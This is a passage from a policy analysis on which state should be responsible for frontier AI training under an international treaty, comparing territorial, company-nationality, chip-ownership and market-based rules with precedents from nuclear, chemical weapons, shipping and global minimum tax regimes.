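The EU has partly filled the gap alone. Since 2024 its carbon market has covered all emissions from voyages between EU ports and half of those from voyages between an EU port and a foreign one. This is a version of the departure-and-arrival option, which the secretariat considered impractical in 1996. The EU could use it because shipping companies now have to report emissions for each voyage. Because the EU counts only half, the country at the other end can count the rest without double counting.

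### Nuclear material

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 aims in part to keep civil nuclear programmes from supplying material for weapons. States without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards, which are inspections and accounting checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Article III, in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, applies these safeguards to peaceful nuclear activities on a state's territory, under its jurisdiction or "carried out under its control anywhere". The 1972 treaty on biological weapons uses almost the same wording.

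This is a *stacked rule*, under which any one of several kinds of link to an activity makes a state responsible. Stacking is meant to close gaps. If the nuclear treaty covered only territory, a government could avoid inspection by running a plant in a country outside the treaty. Because control also counts, that government remains responsible for the plant.

The drawback is that two states can be responsible for the same activity. Suppose a state-owned company from country A runs a fuel plant in country B, and both countries are parties without nuclear weapons. B is responsible because the plant is on its territory, and A because it controls the plant. This does little harm while both only have to allow inspections, but it would confuse the accounts if both reported the same uranium. Under the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, the exporting state is therefore responsible for a shipment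 until the importing state takes over, which must happen by the time the material arrives.

The treaty also bars parties from providing nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless the material will be under safeguards. This resembles the maker variant of the chip-ownership rule, but it applies at the time of sale, when the supplier can still refuse.

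The main winners were the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. The treaty's safeguards duty doesn't apply to them, and each can veto amendments. In return they promised to share civil technology and to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. All five later let the IAEA inspect some civil sites, but under voluntary agreements that let them choose which ones. In 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely. An AI treaty on the same model would exempt countries that already had frontier developers and inspect everyone else. The territorial and company-nationality rules would do almost the reverse.

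### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a closer parallel in one respect, because it had to cover a large private industry that makes dangerous chemicals for ordinary uses. OPCW's *Compliance with Article VII* (1998), a note from the organisation that oversees the convention, lists three duties. A state must prohibit people and companies on its territory, or anywhere else under its jurisdiction, from doing what the convention forbids. It must not permit such activity in any place it controls, and it must extend its criminal law to its own nationals, wherever they are.

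The nationality clause covers only "natural persons", meaning human beings, so a company is mainly the responsibility of the state where it operates, even if it is based elsewhere. Suppose an AI treaty copied these clauses, and an American developer's subsidiary carried out a forbidden training run in a country outside the treaty. The United States would have to be able to prosecute any American engineers who took part. It would also have to stop managers in California from directing the run, since they would be acting on American soil. But if foreign staff planned and ran everything abroad, perhaps no party would have a duty to stop it. An AI treaty could close this gap by extending the nationality clause to companies.

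More than one state can also claim jurisdiction over the same offence. The OPCW note lists the state where it happened, the state where the suspect lives or is in custody, the suspect's home state and any state that suffered damage, and possibly the Netherlands, which hosts the OPCW. The convention doesn't rank these claims, but it requires the states to cooperate and lets any party ask another to prosecute. In practice, states often help only if the act is a crime in both countries, so a state with no law against it can hold up the case.

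Many states took years to pass the necessary laws, and some still haven't. In 1998, 18 months after the convention took effect, only 18 of its 119 parties had sent the OPCW laws that covered their nationals abroad. OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) counts 132 of 193 parties with such laws, up from 122 in 2013, plus nine with partial ones. Another 27 parties have no implementing law at all or haven't reported one. These figures rely on governments' own reports, and some governments told the OPCW that they lacked a full picture of their own legislation.

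These gaps are a reason to keep the territorial duty even where a nationality duty exists. If a suspect's home state has no law covering acts abroad, the state where the offence happened can still prosecute. Likewise, a home state whose law does cover acts abroad can prosecute when the state where the offence happened has no applicable law.

Stacking would be less suitable for a national compute limit because it would count some compute twice. If a treaty stacked the territorial and company-nationality rules, the United States would be responsible for all of the hypothetical Californian model and the Emirates for the 40% trained in Abu Dhabi. Together they would have to count 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a model that took 10²⁷ FLOP to train.

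### The global minimum tax

Tax negotiators needed to avoid this kind of double counting, because otherwise a company would pay tax twice on the same profit. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed, through the OECD, that large multinational groups should pay at least 15% tax on their profits in each country. Each country implements the agreement through its own law, based on common model rules, rather than through a treaty. The rules apply to groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million.

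The rules rank competing claims. If a group pays less than 15% tax in some country, that country, called the source state, may collect the difference first. If it doesn't, the home state of the group's ultimate parent may collect it. If the parent's state doesn't either, the other countries where the group operates may divide it, half by their share of the group's employees and half by their share of its tangible assets, such as buildings and machines.

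Suppose a group with a German parent earns $1 billion in a country that taxes it at 5%. If we ignore a deduction for local staff and assets, its tax rate is 10 percentage points below the 15% minimum, so it owes another $100 million. The group also operates in France and Japan. France has 80% of the group's employees in those two countries and 40% of its tangible assets, so France's share is the average, 60%.

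| Tax collected ($ million) | Source state | Germany | France | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source state collects | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the source state declines | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Source state and Germany decline | 0 | 0 | 60 | 40 |

The total is $100 million in every row, so ranked claims satisfy the allocation formula and let another government collect the money when one does nothing. They also give the source state a strong reason to act, since the group would pay the same amount anyway and declining would give the money to another country. The United Arab Emirates, whose normal corporate tax rate is 9%, introduced a 15% minimum for large groups in 2025. The rules were meant to discourage countries from competing through low taxes, but they let low-tax countries keep the extra revenue.

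Ranked claims would work in the same way for AI only if attribution brought something states wanted. If the host state had the first right to license and inspect a training run, and lost it to the developer's home state by not using it, a host such as the Emirates would have good reason to set up a competent inspectorate. But if attribution brought only reporting duties and a charge against a compute limit, the host would gain by declining and leaving the burden to a home state such as the United States. The treaty would then have to require the host to act, with the later claims applying if it didn't.

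### The exception for American groups

The United States had supported the 2021 agreement, but Congress never passed the rules into law. In January 2025 the new Trump administration declared that the agreement had no force in the United States. Republicans in Congress then proposed higher taxes on investors from countries that applied the third claim to American companies. They dropped the proposal in June, after the other G7 members agreed that American corporate groups should be exempt from part of the system.

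In January 2026 the wider group of more than 140 countries accepted this "side-by-side" arrangement. For corporate groups with an American parent, it removes the second and third claims but keeps the source state's. The justification is that the United States has its own minimum tax on its companies' foreign profits. Any country with a similar system can apply for the same treatment, but only the United States qualified at the start.

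If the group in the example had an American parent and the source state declined to collect the $100 million, France and Japan could no longer collect it instead. The American tax is easier on some companies because it lets them average the tax rates on their foreign profits. Suppose the group also earned $1 billion in a country that taxed it at 25%. Its average rate abroad would be 15%, and it would probably owe the United States little or nothing more. Under the original rules, the high tax in one country would not have offset the low tax in another.

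A powerful home state therefore changed a rule that most of the world had accepted, within about a year of deciding to oppose it. The United States had influence partly through the threat of retaliation and partly because so many large companies are based there that a global minimum tax would cover much less without them. The United States would have both advantages in negotiations over AI, where its share of the leading developers is even larger.

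The American victory was limited. Foreign governments gave up the right to top up an American group's taxes on profits from third countries, but they kept the right to tax profits made on their own territory. An American company in Abu Dhabi, for example, still has to pay the Emirati minimum tax. The arrangement is less than a year old, and the countries plan to review it by 2029.

### Which rules lasted

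Duties based on territory have lasted best. They remain central to the nuclear and chemical treaties, and those in the minimum tax still apply to American groups. Rules that cover activity in another state's territory or by its companies have a weaker record. About three in ten parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention report no law, even a partial one, covering their nationals abroad, and American groups are no longer subject to the later claims in the minimum tax.

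Governments left the question open for shipping partly because no country's territory covers a whole ocean voyage, so every complete option depended on a looser link than territory. AI training is more like a chemical plant than a voyage, because each part of a run takes place in a data centre in some country. A territorial rule would therefore cover all training if every host country joined the treaty. It would help much less in deciding who should answer for a model after release, when copies can be in many countries at once.

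Powerful states have also tended to avoid obligations that would put them under other governments' authority. The nuclear powers exempted themselves from compulsory inspections, and the United States is resisting a compulsory price on shipping emissions. But China supports the shipping plan even though its companies own a large fleet, so size alone doesn't determine a government's position. The United States also accepts many taxes that other countries impose on income its companies earn there, perhaps because it wants to tax foreign companies at home.

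The Chemical Weapons Convention is the hardest case to fit into this pattern. It exempts no class of states, and no country has a veto in its executive council. Russia and the United States had by far the largest declared stockpiles, roughly 40,000 and 28,000 tonnes, and so the heaviest duties. Both destroyed their declared weapons under international inspection, Russia by 2017 and the United States by 2023, at a cost of many billions of dollars. Neither received special authority in return that could explain why it accepted these duties.

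The burden was in some ways lighter than it looks. Before the convention existed, both governments had decided they could do without most of these weapons, and in 1990 they agreed to stop making them and destroy most of their stocks. The US law that implements the convention also lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, and bars inspectors from sending samples abroad for analysis. A party can demand a surprise inspection of another, but none did so in the convention's first 25 years.

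Despite these reservations, the convention shows that powerful states will sometimes accept a heavy burden without special authority when their main rivals accept it too and the activity has lost much of its value to them. An AI treaty could meet the first condition if the United States and China accepted equal duties. The second would be much harder to meet because both governments regard frontier AI as a source of economic and military strength.

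## Which rule could be agreed, checked and enforced

An attribution rule has to meet three conditions to work in a treaty. The United States and China would both have to sign a treaty that contained it, because they account for almost all frontier training. Other states would have to be able to check whether the responsible state was keeping its promises. The responsible state would also need enough power over the developer to make it comply.

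### Where the talks stand

The United States and China discussed AI within their trade talks for the first time in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Later that month, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, they agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The next round was set for November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what notice each side would give the other.

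The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, planned a November dialogue in Shenzhen to share methods of testing models and create a direct alert channel for serious incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi met there for about an hour on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Reuters in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

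Xinhua's official account of the meeting is vaguer. It reports that Xi called on both countries to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it does not mention military decisions. Neither Reuters nor Xinhua mentions a separate session of the dialogue or an exchange of testing methods. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the military understanding would work more than a week after the meeting.

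The two governments have announced nothing about attribution. A hotline doesn't need an attribution rule, since either side can call the other about any model. A duty to give warning does need one, because if a Chinese model caused an incident from a data centre in Malaysia, a treaty would have to settle whether China or Malaysia had to report it.

Progress on AI may be slow. George Chen, a consultant who was in Shenzhen, said farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs are the main unresolved issue.

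The United Nations is working on a broader process. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel to assess evidence on AI and a forum for discussion, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is due to meet in Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Both deal only with civilian AI, and neither has a mandate to negotiate binding duties or decide who would bear them.

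### Would the United States and China both sign?

An American export rule that took effect three days before the Shenzhen meeting gives some idea of what Washington would want from a treaty. The rule brings controls on the remote use of American chips closer to those on shipping them (BIS, 2026). Data centres abroad must now identify their end users if they serve companies in countries such as China, Russia and Iran (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026). Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need additional licences. The rule targets companies "headquartered in countries of concern", and data centres must also look for indirect ownership and control (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026).

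This rule already combines several kinds of link. The United States can impose it because American companies design the chips. The United States identifies the customers it distrusts by nationality, and much of the work falls on data centres in host states. It did not need China or Malaysia to agree, so American negotiators would compare any treaty with what their government can do alone.

The territorial rule has the best chance of agreement. It ranks in the middle for both governments whether attribution brings burden or authority, and neither would have to recognise the other's authority over training in its own territory. The American licences for five countries suggest that the US government has doubts about some host governments, but inspections could partly reduce them.

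The United States and China both like the **company-nationality rule** as a source of authority, and both have used it, the United States against Anthropic and China against Manus. But it would make China responsible for supervising training by Chinese companies in Malaysia. The November rule shows that the United States would rather block such training than trust China to supervise it, and China has little more reason to trust American supervision of OpenAI. The two countries would probably agree to the rule only if it included equal duties and outside inspection.

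China would almost certainly reject the **chip-ownership rule** because it would give the United States a recognised right to stop Chinese developers' work on rented chips. The **deployment-market rule** fails because the main thing either government could gain from a treaty is a promise about the other's training. A rule that placed the duties on India, Europe and other users would give neither government that promise, even if it lowered the American burden.

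### What other governments can check

The territorial rule usually makes it clear which state is responsible, because a data centre has a fixed location. Satellites can show its buildings and cooling equipment, and its power supply gives a rough upper limit on the number of chips.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would make governments declare every cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents. The chips for a 16-chip cluster cost about $500,000 in 2025 and draw perhaps 13 kW, too little to notice from outside. The draft bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires a report for runs above 10²² FLOP. At 30% of its capacity in 16-bit arithmetic, a 16-chip cluster would take almost seven years to reach the banned level but only 24 days to reach the reporting threshold. The declaration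 rule is therefore a reasonable way to police the ban, but it works poorly for the reporting requirement because clusters too small to be declared can still carry out runs that must be reported.

A satellite also can't distinguish training from inference, so other governments need a way to check what the chips are doing. The *Tentative Draft* lists several methods, including inspectors, cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and mechanisms built into or added to the chips. Inspectors could also repeat part of a declared training run on their own machines, using the operator's records and copies of the model saved at intervals. If the results didn't match, the records would be false or incomplete.

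Another method restricts the connections between chips. Large training runs need thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, whereas a small group of chips can serve users on its own, so slow links between groups would obstruct training but still allow inference. Some of these methods are not ready for use. The draft requires its inspection agency to develop better ones, and requires chips to stay off if the available methods can't give enough assurance. All of the methods need access to the data centre, so checking depends on the host state letting inspectors in, whatever the attribution rule.

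Company registers and annual reports usually show a developer's home state, but not what it is training. Under the company-nationality rule, other governments would therefore rely more on information from people. The *Tentative Draft* provides for interviews with former AI researchers and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. These measures might work well in California but would be less reliable in a country that can stop its citizens from leaving, as China did with two of Manus's founders.

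Chip records fall between these two. Under the draft, each government would list the type, number and location of the AI chips in its clusters within 120 days, with serial numbers where available, and update the list at least every 90 days. It would also give at least 14 days' notice before any transfer. The register would work best for new chips, since some existing ones, like Megaspeed's, are already hard to trace.

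Sales are the easiest thing to observe, since any government can buy access to a commercial model and test it. But a government that monitored only sales would discover a forbidden training run only after it had finished.

### Who can stop a training run

In the hypothetical example of the Oracle cluster in Johor, a different state holds each of the three kinds of control. Malaysia can cut the power, China can give orders to ByteDance, and the United States can tell Oracle to end ByteDance's access. Suppose a treaty forbids the run and the three governments disagree about stopping it.

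The United States could probably act fastest. If Oracle runs the site, it can disconnect a customer remotely, and an American order can take effect quickly, as Anthropic's overnight suspension of its models showed. Malaysia could cut the power within hours, but only if it knew about the run and had a law that allowed it to intervene. A Chinese order to ByteDance might also work within hours if the government were determined, though its order to undo the sale of Manus came four months after the companies announced the deal.

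The speed of an investigation depends heavily on whether the company is willing to help. The United States has taken much longer to investigate Megaspeed. The Commerce Department opened its inquiry in 2024, asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and visited the company's premises with Singapore's police the next month. The Justice Department is still pursuing the case, ABC News reports. American law gave the Commerce Department jurisdiction over the chips, but its staff needed the host government's help to inspect them.

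Any one of the three governments can stop the Johor run, so disagreement among them makes it more likely to stop. The exception is if the host government takes over the site and keeps the machines running against the owner's wishes.

Keeping a training run stopped is harder, because developers save copies of a model during training. ByteDance could resume from the latest copy on other chips, and China could prevent that but Malaysia and Oracle could not. The host state and the chip owner's state can interrupt training at a site, but normally only the developer's home state can make the company abandon the run.

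The table gives the results of the three tests, assuming that the treaty mainly covers training.

| Rule | Would the US and China both sign? | Could another state check? | Could the responsible state enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territorial | Probably | Yes at large sites, with inspectors; no at very small ones | Yes at the site; no if the developer resumes elsewhere |
| Company-nationality | Possibly, with equal duties and inspections | Can usually identify the company, but not see its training | Yes, if the company's managers and assets are at home |
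| Chip-ownership | No, because China would refuse | Partly; best for newly made chips | Can end a rental quickly, but has little other power over the customer |
| Deployment-market | Unlikely for duties about training | Can see sales, but not shares or unreleased models | Only after release, and only in its own market |

The territorial rule does best on the first two tests. On the third, it and the company-nationality rule cover each other's gaps.

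### The rules that treaty drafts assume

Recent drafts rarely choose a single rule. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* requires each party to prevent dangerous development "within their borders and jurisdictions". Since the clause names borders separately, jurisdiction presumably extends beyond them, at least to a party's own companies. The article on training covers "any entity within its jurisdiction", a phrase also used in the superintelligence draft discussed earlier. The treaty draft probably combines the territory and nationality rules, but it doesn't define jurisdiction.

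The treaty's practical duties fall mostly on host states, which must find their larger clusters, gather them into declared facilities and keep them open to monitoring. If the treaty's agency calls a surprise inspection, the host state must give access within 24 hours. The United States would do most of this work because it hosts most of the chips, but the Emirates would have to do it for chips on their territory that serve American developers. Home states must monitor or ban certain AI research and penalise those who break the rules.

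The draft also separates paying for the treaty from responsibility for AI. Members would fund the agency on a scale derived from the UN's budget scale, which reflects national income. For 2025 to 2027, the UN scale assigns 22% to the United States and about 20% to China. A treaty could therefore have rich importing states contribute money without attributing any training to them.

Authority is less concentrated in this draft than in the superintelligence draft. A 15-member council would decide most questions by majority. The United States, China, Russia, Britain and France would have permanent seats but no veto, and Brazil or India could win one of the ten elected seats. The United States and China would probably find this harder to accept than the arrangement that lets each block the other.

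Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty that concentrates on developers. Above a compute threshold, it would require audits of a developer's models, information security and internal governance. A network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. This design fits the company-nationality rule best, because a company's home state can most easily make it open its management and security to auditors. It would burden the United States and China most. China would be very unlikely to accept the network's authority unless the network included a Chinese body, and their list of institutes for early 2025 includes none.

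Some other proposals would avoid the need to attribute the largest models to individual states. Miotti and Wasil, for example, would let only a multinational consortium train models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. No single state would then be responsible for those models, but the parties would still need a rule to decide which state had to stop a private company from training one itself.

Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* includes a chip agreement that assigns responsibility by territory. Each state would regulate frontier training within its borders, an international agency would certify its regulatory system, and states without a certified system could not import advanced chips. The agreement would burden host and importing states, which would need certification to keep buying chips. States that supply chips, above all the United States, would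 gain authority.

Belfield's agreement offers hosts a strong reason to comply, but China has less reason to. According to Bessent, the best chip that China can buy under licence is Nvidia's H200, and Chinese companies have ordered few of them because China is trying to build its own supply. He thinks China is many years behind. If so, better chips might still tempt it to join, but to offer them the United States would have to reverse a policy it tightened in November.

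### Territory alone

The simplest treaty would make each state responsible for training in its territory and give the others a right to inspect. The parties would not need to agree on the nationality of Google DeepMind or trace the owners of Megaspeed. Inspectors have to go to the data centre anyway, so the state that admits them would also be responsible for what they find.

Developers could respond to a territorial treaty by training in a country outside it, but supporters can answer that restricting chip sales would make this difficult. The *Tentative Draft* presumes approval for chip sales between parties and refusal for sales to anyone else, so a new host outside the treaty would have trouble equipping a large site. If both the United States and China joined, Nvidia and Huawei would be subject to the same restriction. It would not affect chips already in a non-party's data centres, and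 it would be less effective if developers learned to train strong models on fewer chips.

Hosts pose a separate difficulty. The Emirates would have to inspect and possibly stop American developers, who bring them investment, and would gain no authority they don't already have on their own territory. They would probably ask for something in return, most likely chips. The Middle East Institute has proposed exchanging Gulf energy and capital for guaranteed American chips, and that deal could include inspection duties as well. A firm guarantee would matter a lot to the Emirati government, whose largest project depends on export licences that Washington can delay.

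The Gulf hosts might also ask for foreign developers' models not to count against any national limit on the hosts, and for help defending their data centres after the Iranian attacks. The first request is easy to grant under a treaty that only bans or licenses individual runs. The second could be expensive. The United States may also hesitate to guarantee chips, because it could no longer threaten to withhold them. It could keep part of that threat by making the guarantee depend on successful inspections, roughly as in Belfield's agreement.

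Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil could expect a similar bargain. All five now face additional American licensing requirements because the Commerce Department considers them likely routes for diverted chips. A treaty could remove those requirements for any country that registered its chips and admitted inspectors.

Even if every host state joined, a rule based on territory alone would place no duty on the developer's home state. If Malaysia stopped ByteDance's training run in Johor, China would not have to prevent ByteDance from resuming it in another country.

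### Territory and company nationality together

Adding a duty based on the company's nationality closes that gap. The host state would be responsible for what happens at the site, and the home state for what the company's managers decide. Nuclear and chemical weapons treaties already base states' duties on territory combined with other links to the state.

If two states are responsible, each may leave the work to the other. Their orders could also conflict, with the host licensing a run that the home state has forbidden. A treaty can reduce the first problem by giving them different tasks. The host would register chips, admit inspectors and cut off access or power. The home state would collect the developer's training plans, audit its security and make sure that the developer didn't restart a forbidden run elsewhere. The host would then be at fault if an inspection failed because inspectors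 weren't let in, and the home state would have to explain why it had accepted a false plan if the developer submitted one.

If a home state and a host state give conflicting orders, the stricter order could apply. This rule suits a treaty against dangerous training, but it would let a home state stop a host from developing its own industry with foreign partners. The Gulf hosts would dislike that and might ask for a right to appeal to the treaty's agency.

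The parties would also have to agree on each developer's nationality. There are few frontier developers, so naming each one and its home state in an annex may be easier than using a general test. There is a precedent in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which, as the *Tentative Draft* notes, listed by name the ships that its parties had to scrap. With an annex, Britain and the United States could settle the status of Google DeepMind when they signed, instead of arguing about it during an incident. New developers would need a default, such as the home state of the ultimate parent company, until the parties next revised the list.

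If the treaty sets national compute limits, it could avoid double counting by attributing each run only to the developer's home state and leaving the host state with inspection duties. That would please the Gulf states, but the United States would probably resist because most of the leading developers are based there.

The United States and China would each take on more obligations than under a rule based on territory alone. In return, each would get inspectors at the other's data centres and a promise that covered the other's companies abroad. The November export rule suggests that the United States badly wants some control over Chinese training in third countries. China would give up a freedom it is already losing, since the same rule makes it harder to rent American chips abroad.

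### An ordered list, with market access as a fallback

A third design borrows from the global minimum tax and ranks the states, with the host state acting first. If it doesn't act, the developer's home state takes over, then the chip owner's home state. If none of these states acts, the states where the developer wants to sell can keep the model out of their markets.

This order helps when one government cannot or will not act, but waiting for each government in turn takes time. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP spread over 90 days does about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP a day, so it would pass the *Tentative Draft*'s limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in just over two hours. The draft gives a government accused of breaking the treaty five days to explain itself, by which time the run would have done more than 50 times the permitted amount.

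Since any of the three governments with control over the run can interrupt it, the treaty could let each of them pause it immediately and use the order only to decide who may allow it to restart. A government could abuse this power to slow a rival, as the United States might with a Chinese run in Johor. A pause could therefore expire after, say, three days unless the treaty's agency confirmed it. Losing three days of a 90-day run, or about 3%, is tolerable once, but the treaty would also need to cap repeated pauses, much as the *Tentative Draft* normally limits surprise inspections to 20 a year in any one country.

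The market fallback is the most doubtful part. It would miss unreleased and downloadable models, and it would let Europe or India act when the United States had declined to. American companies were exempted from a roughly similar rule under the minimum tax, and the American government would probably demand the same exemption here.

The United States might accept a narrower version that applied only to models trained in countries outside the treaty. Trager and colleagues proposed something similar in 2023. An international organisation would certify countries rather than companies, and members would refuse imports whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries. The United States would have little to fear from such a system because it would be a member. A developer that moved to an uncertified country would lose access to both the American and European markets, a much larger penalty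 than any one importing state could impose.

That still leaves a developer that doesn't need customers, such as a government laboratory in a state outside the treaty. For such cases, the *Tentative Draft* allows cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military attacks on AI hardware. An attack would hit the host's territory whichever state the treaty held responsible, so a host that accepted a foreign developer's chips and refused inspectors would be taking a serious risk.
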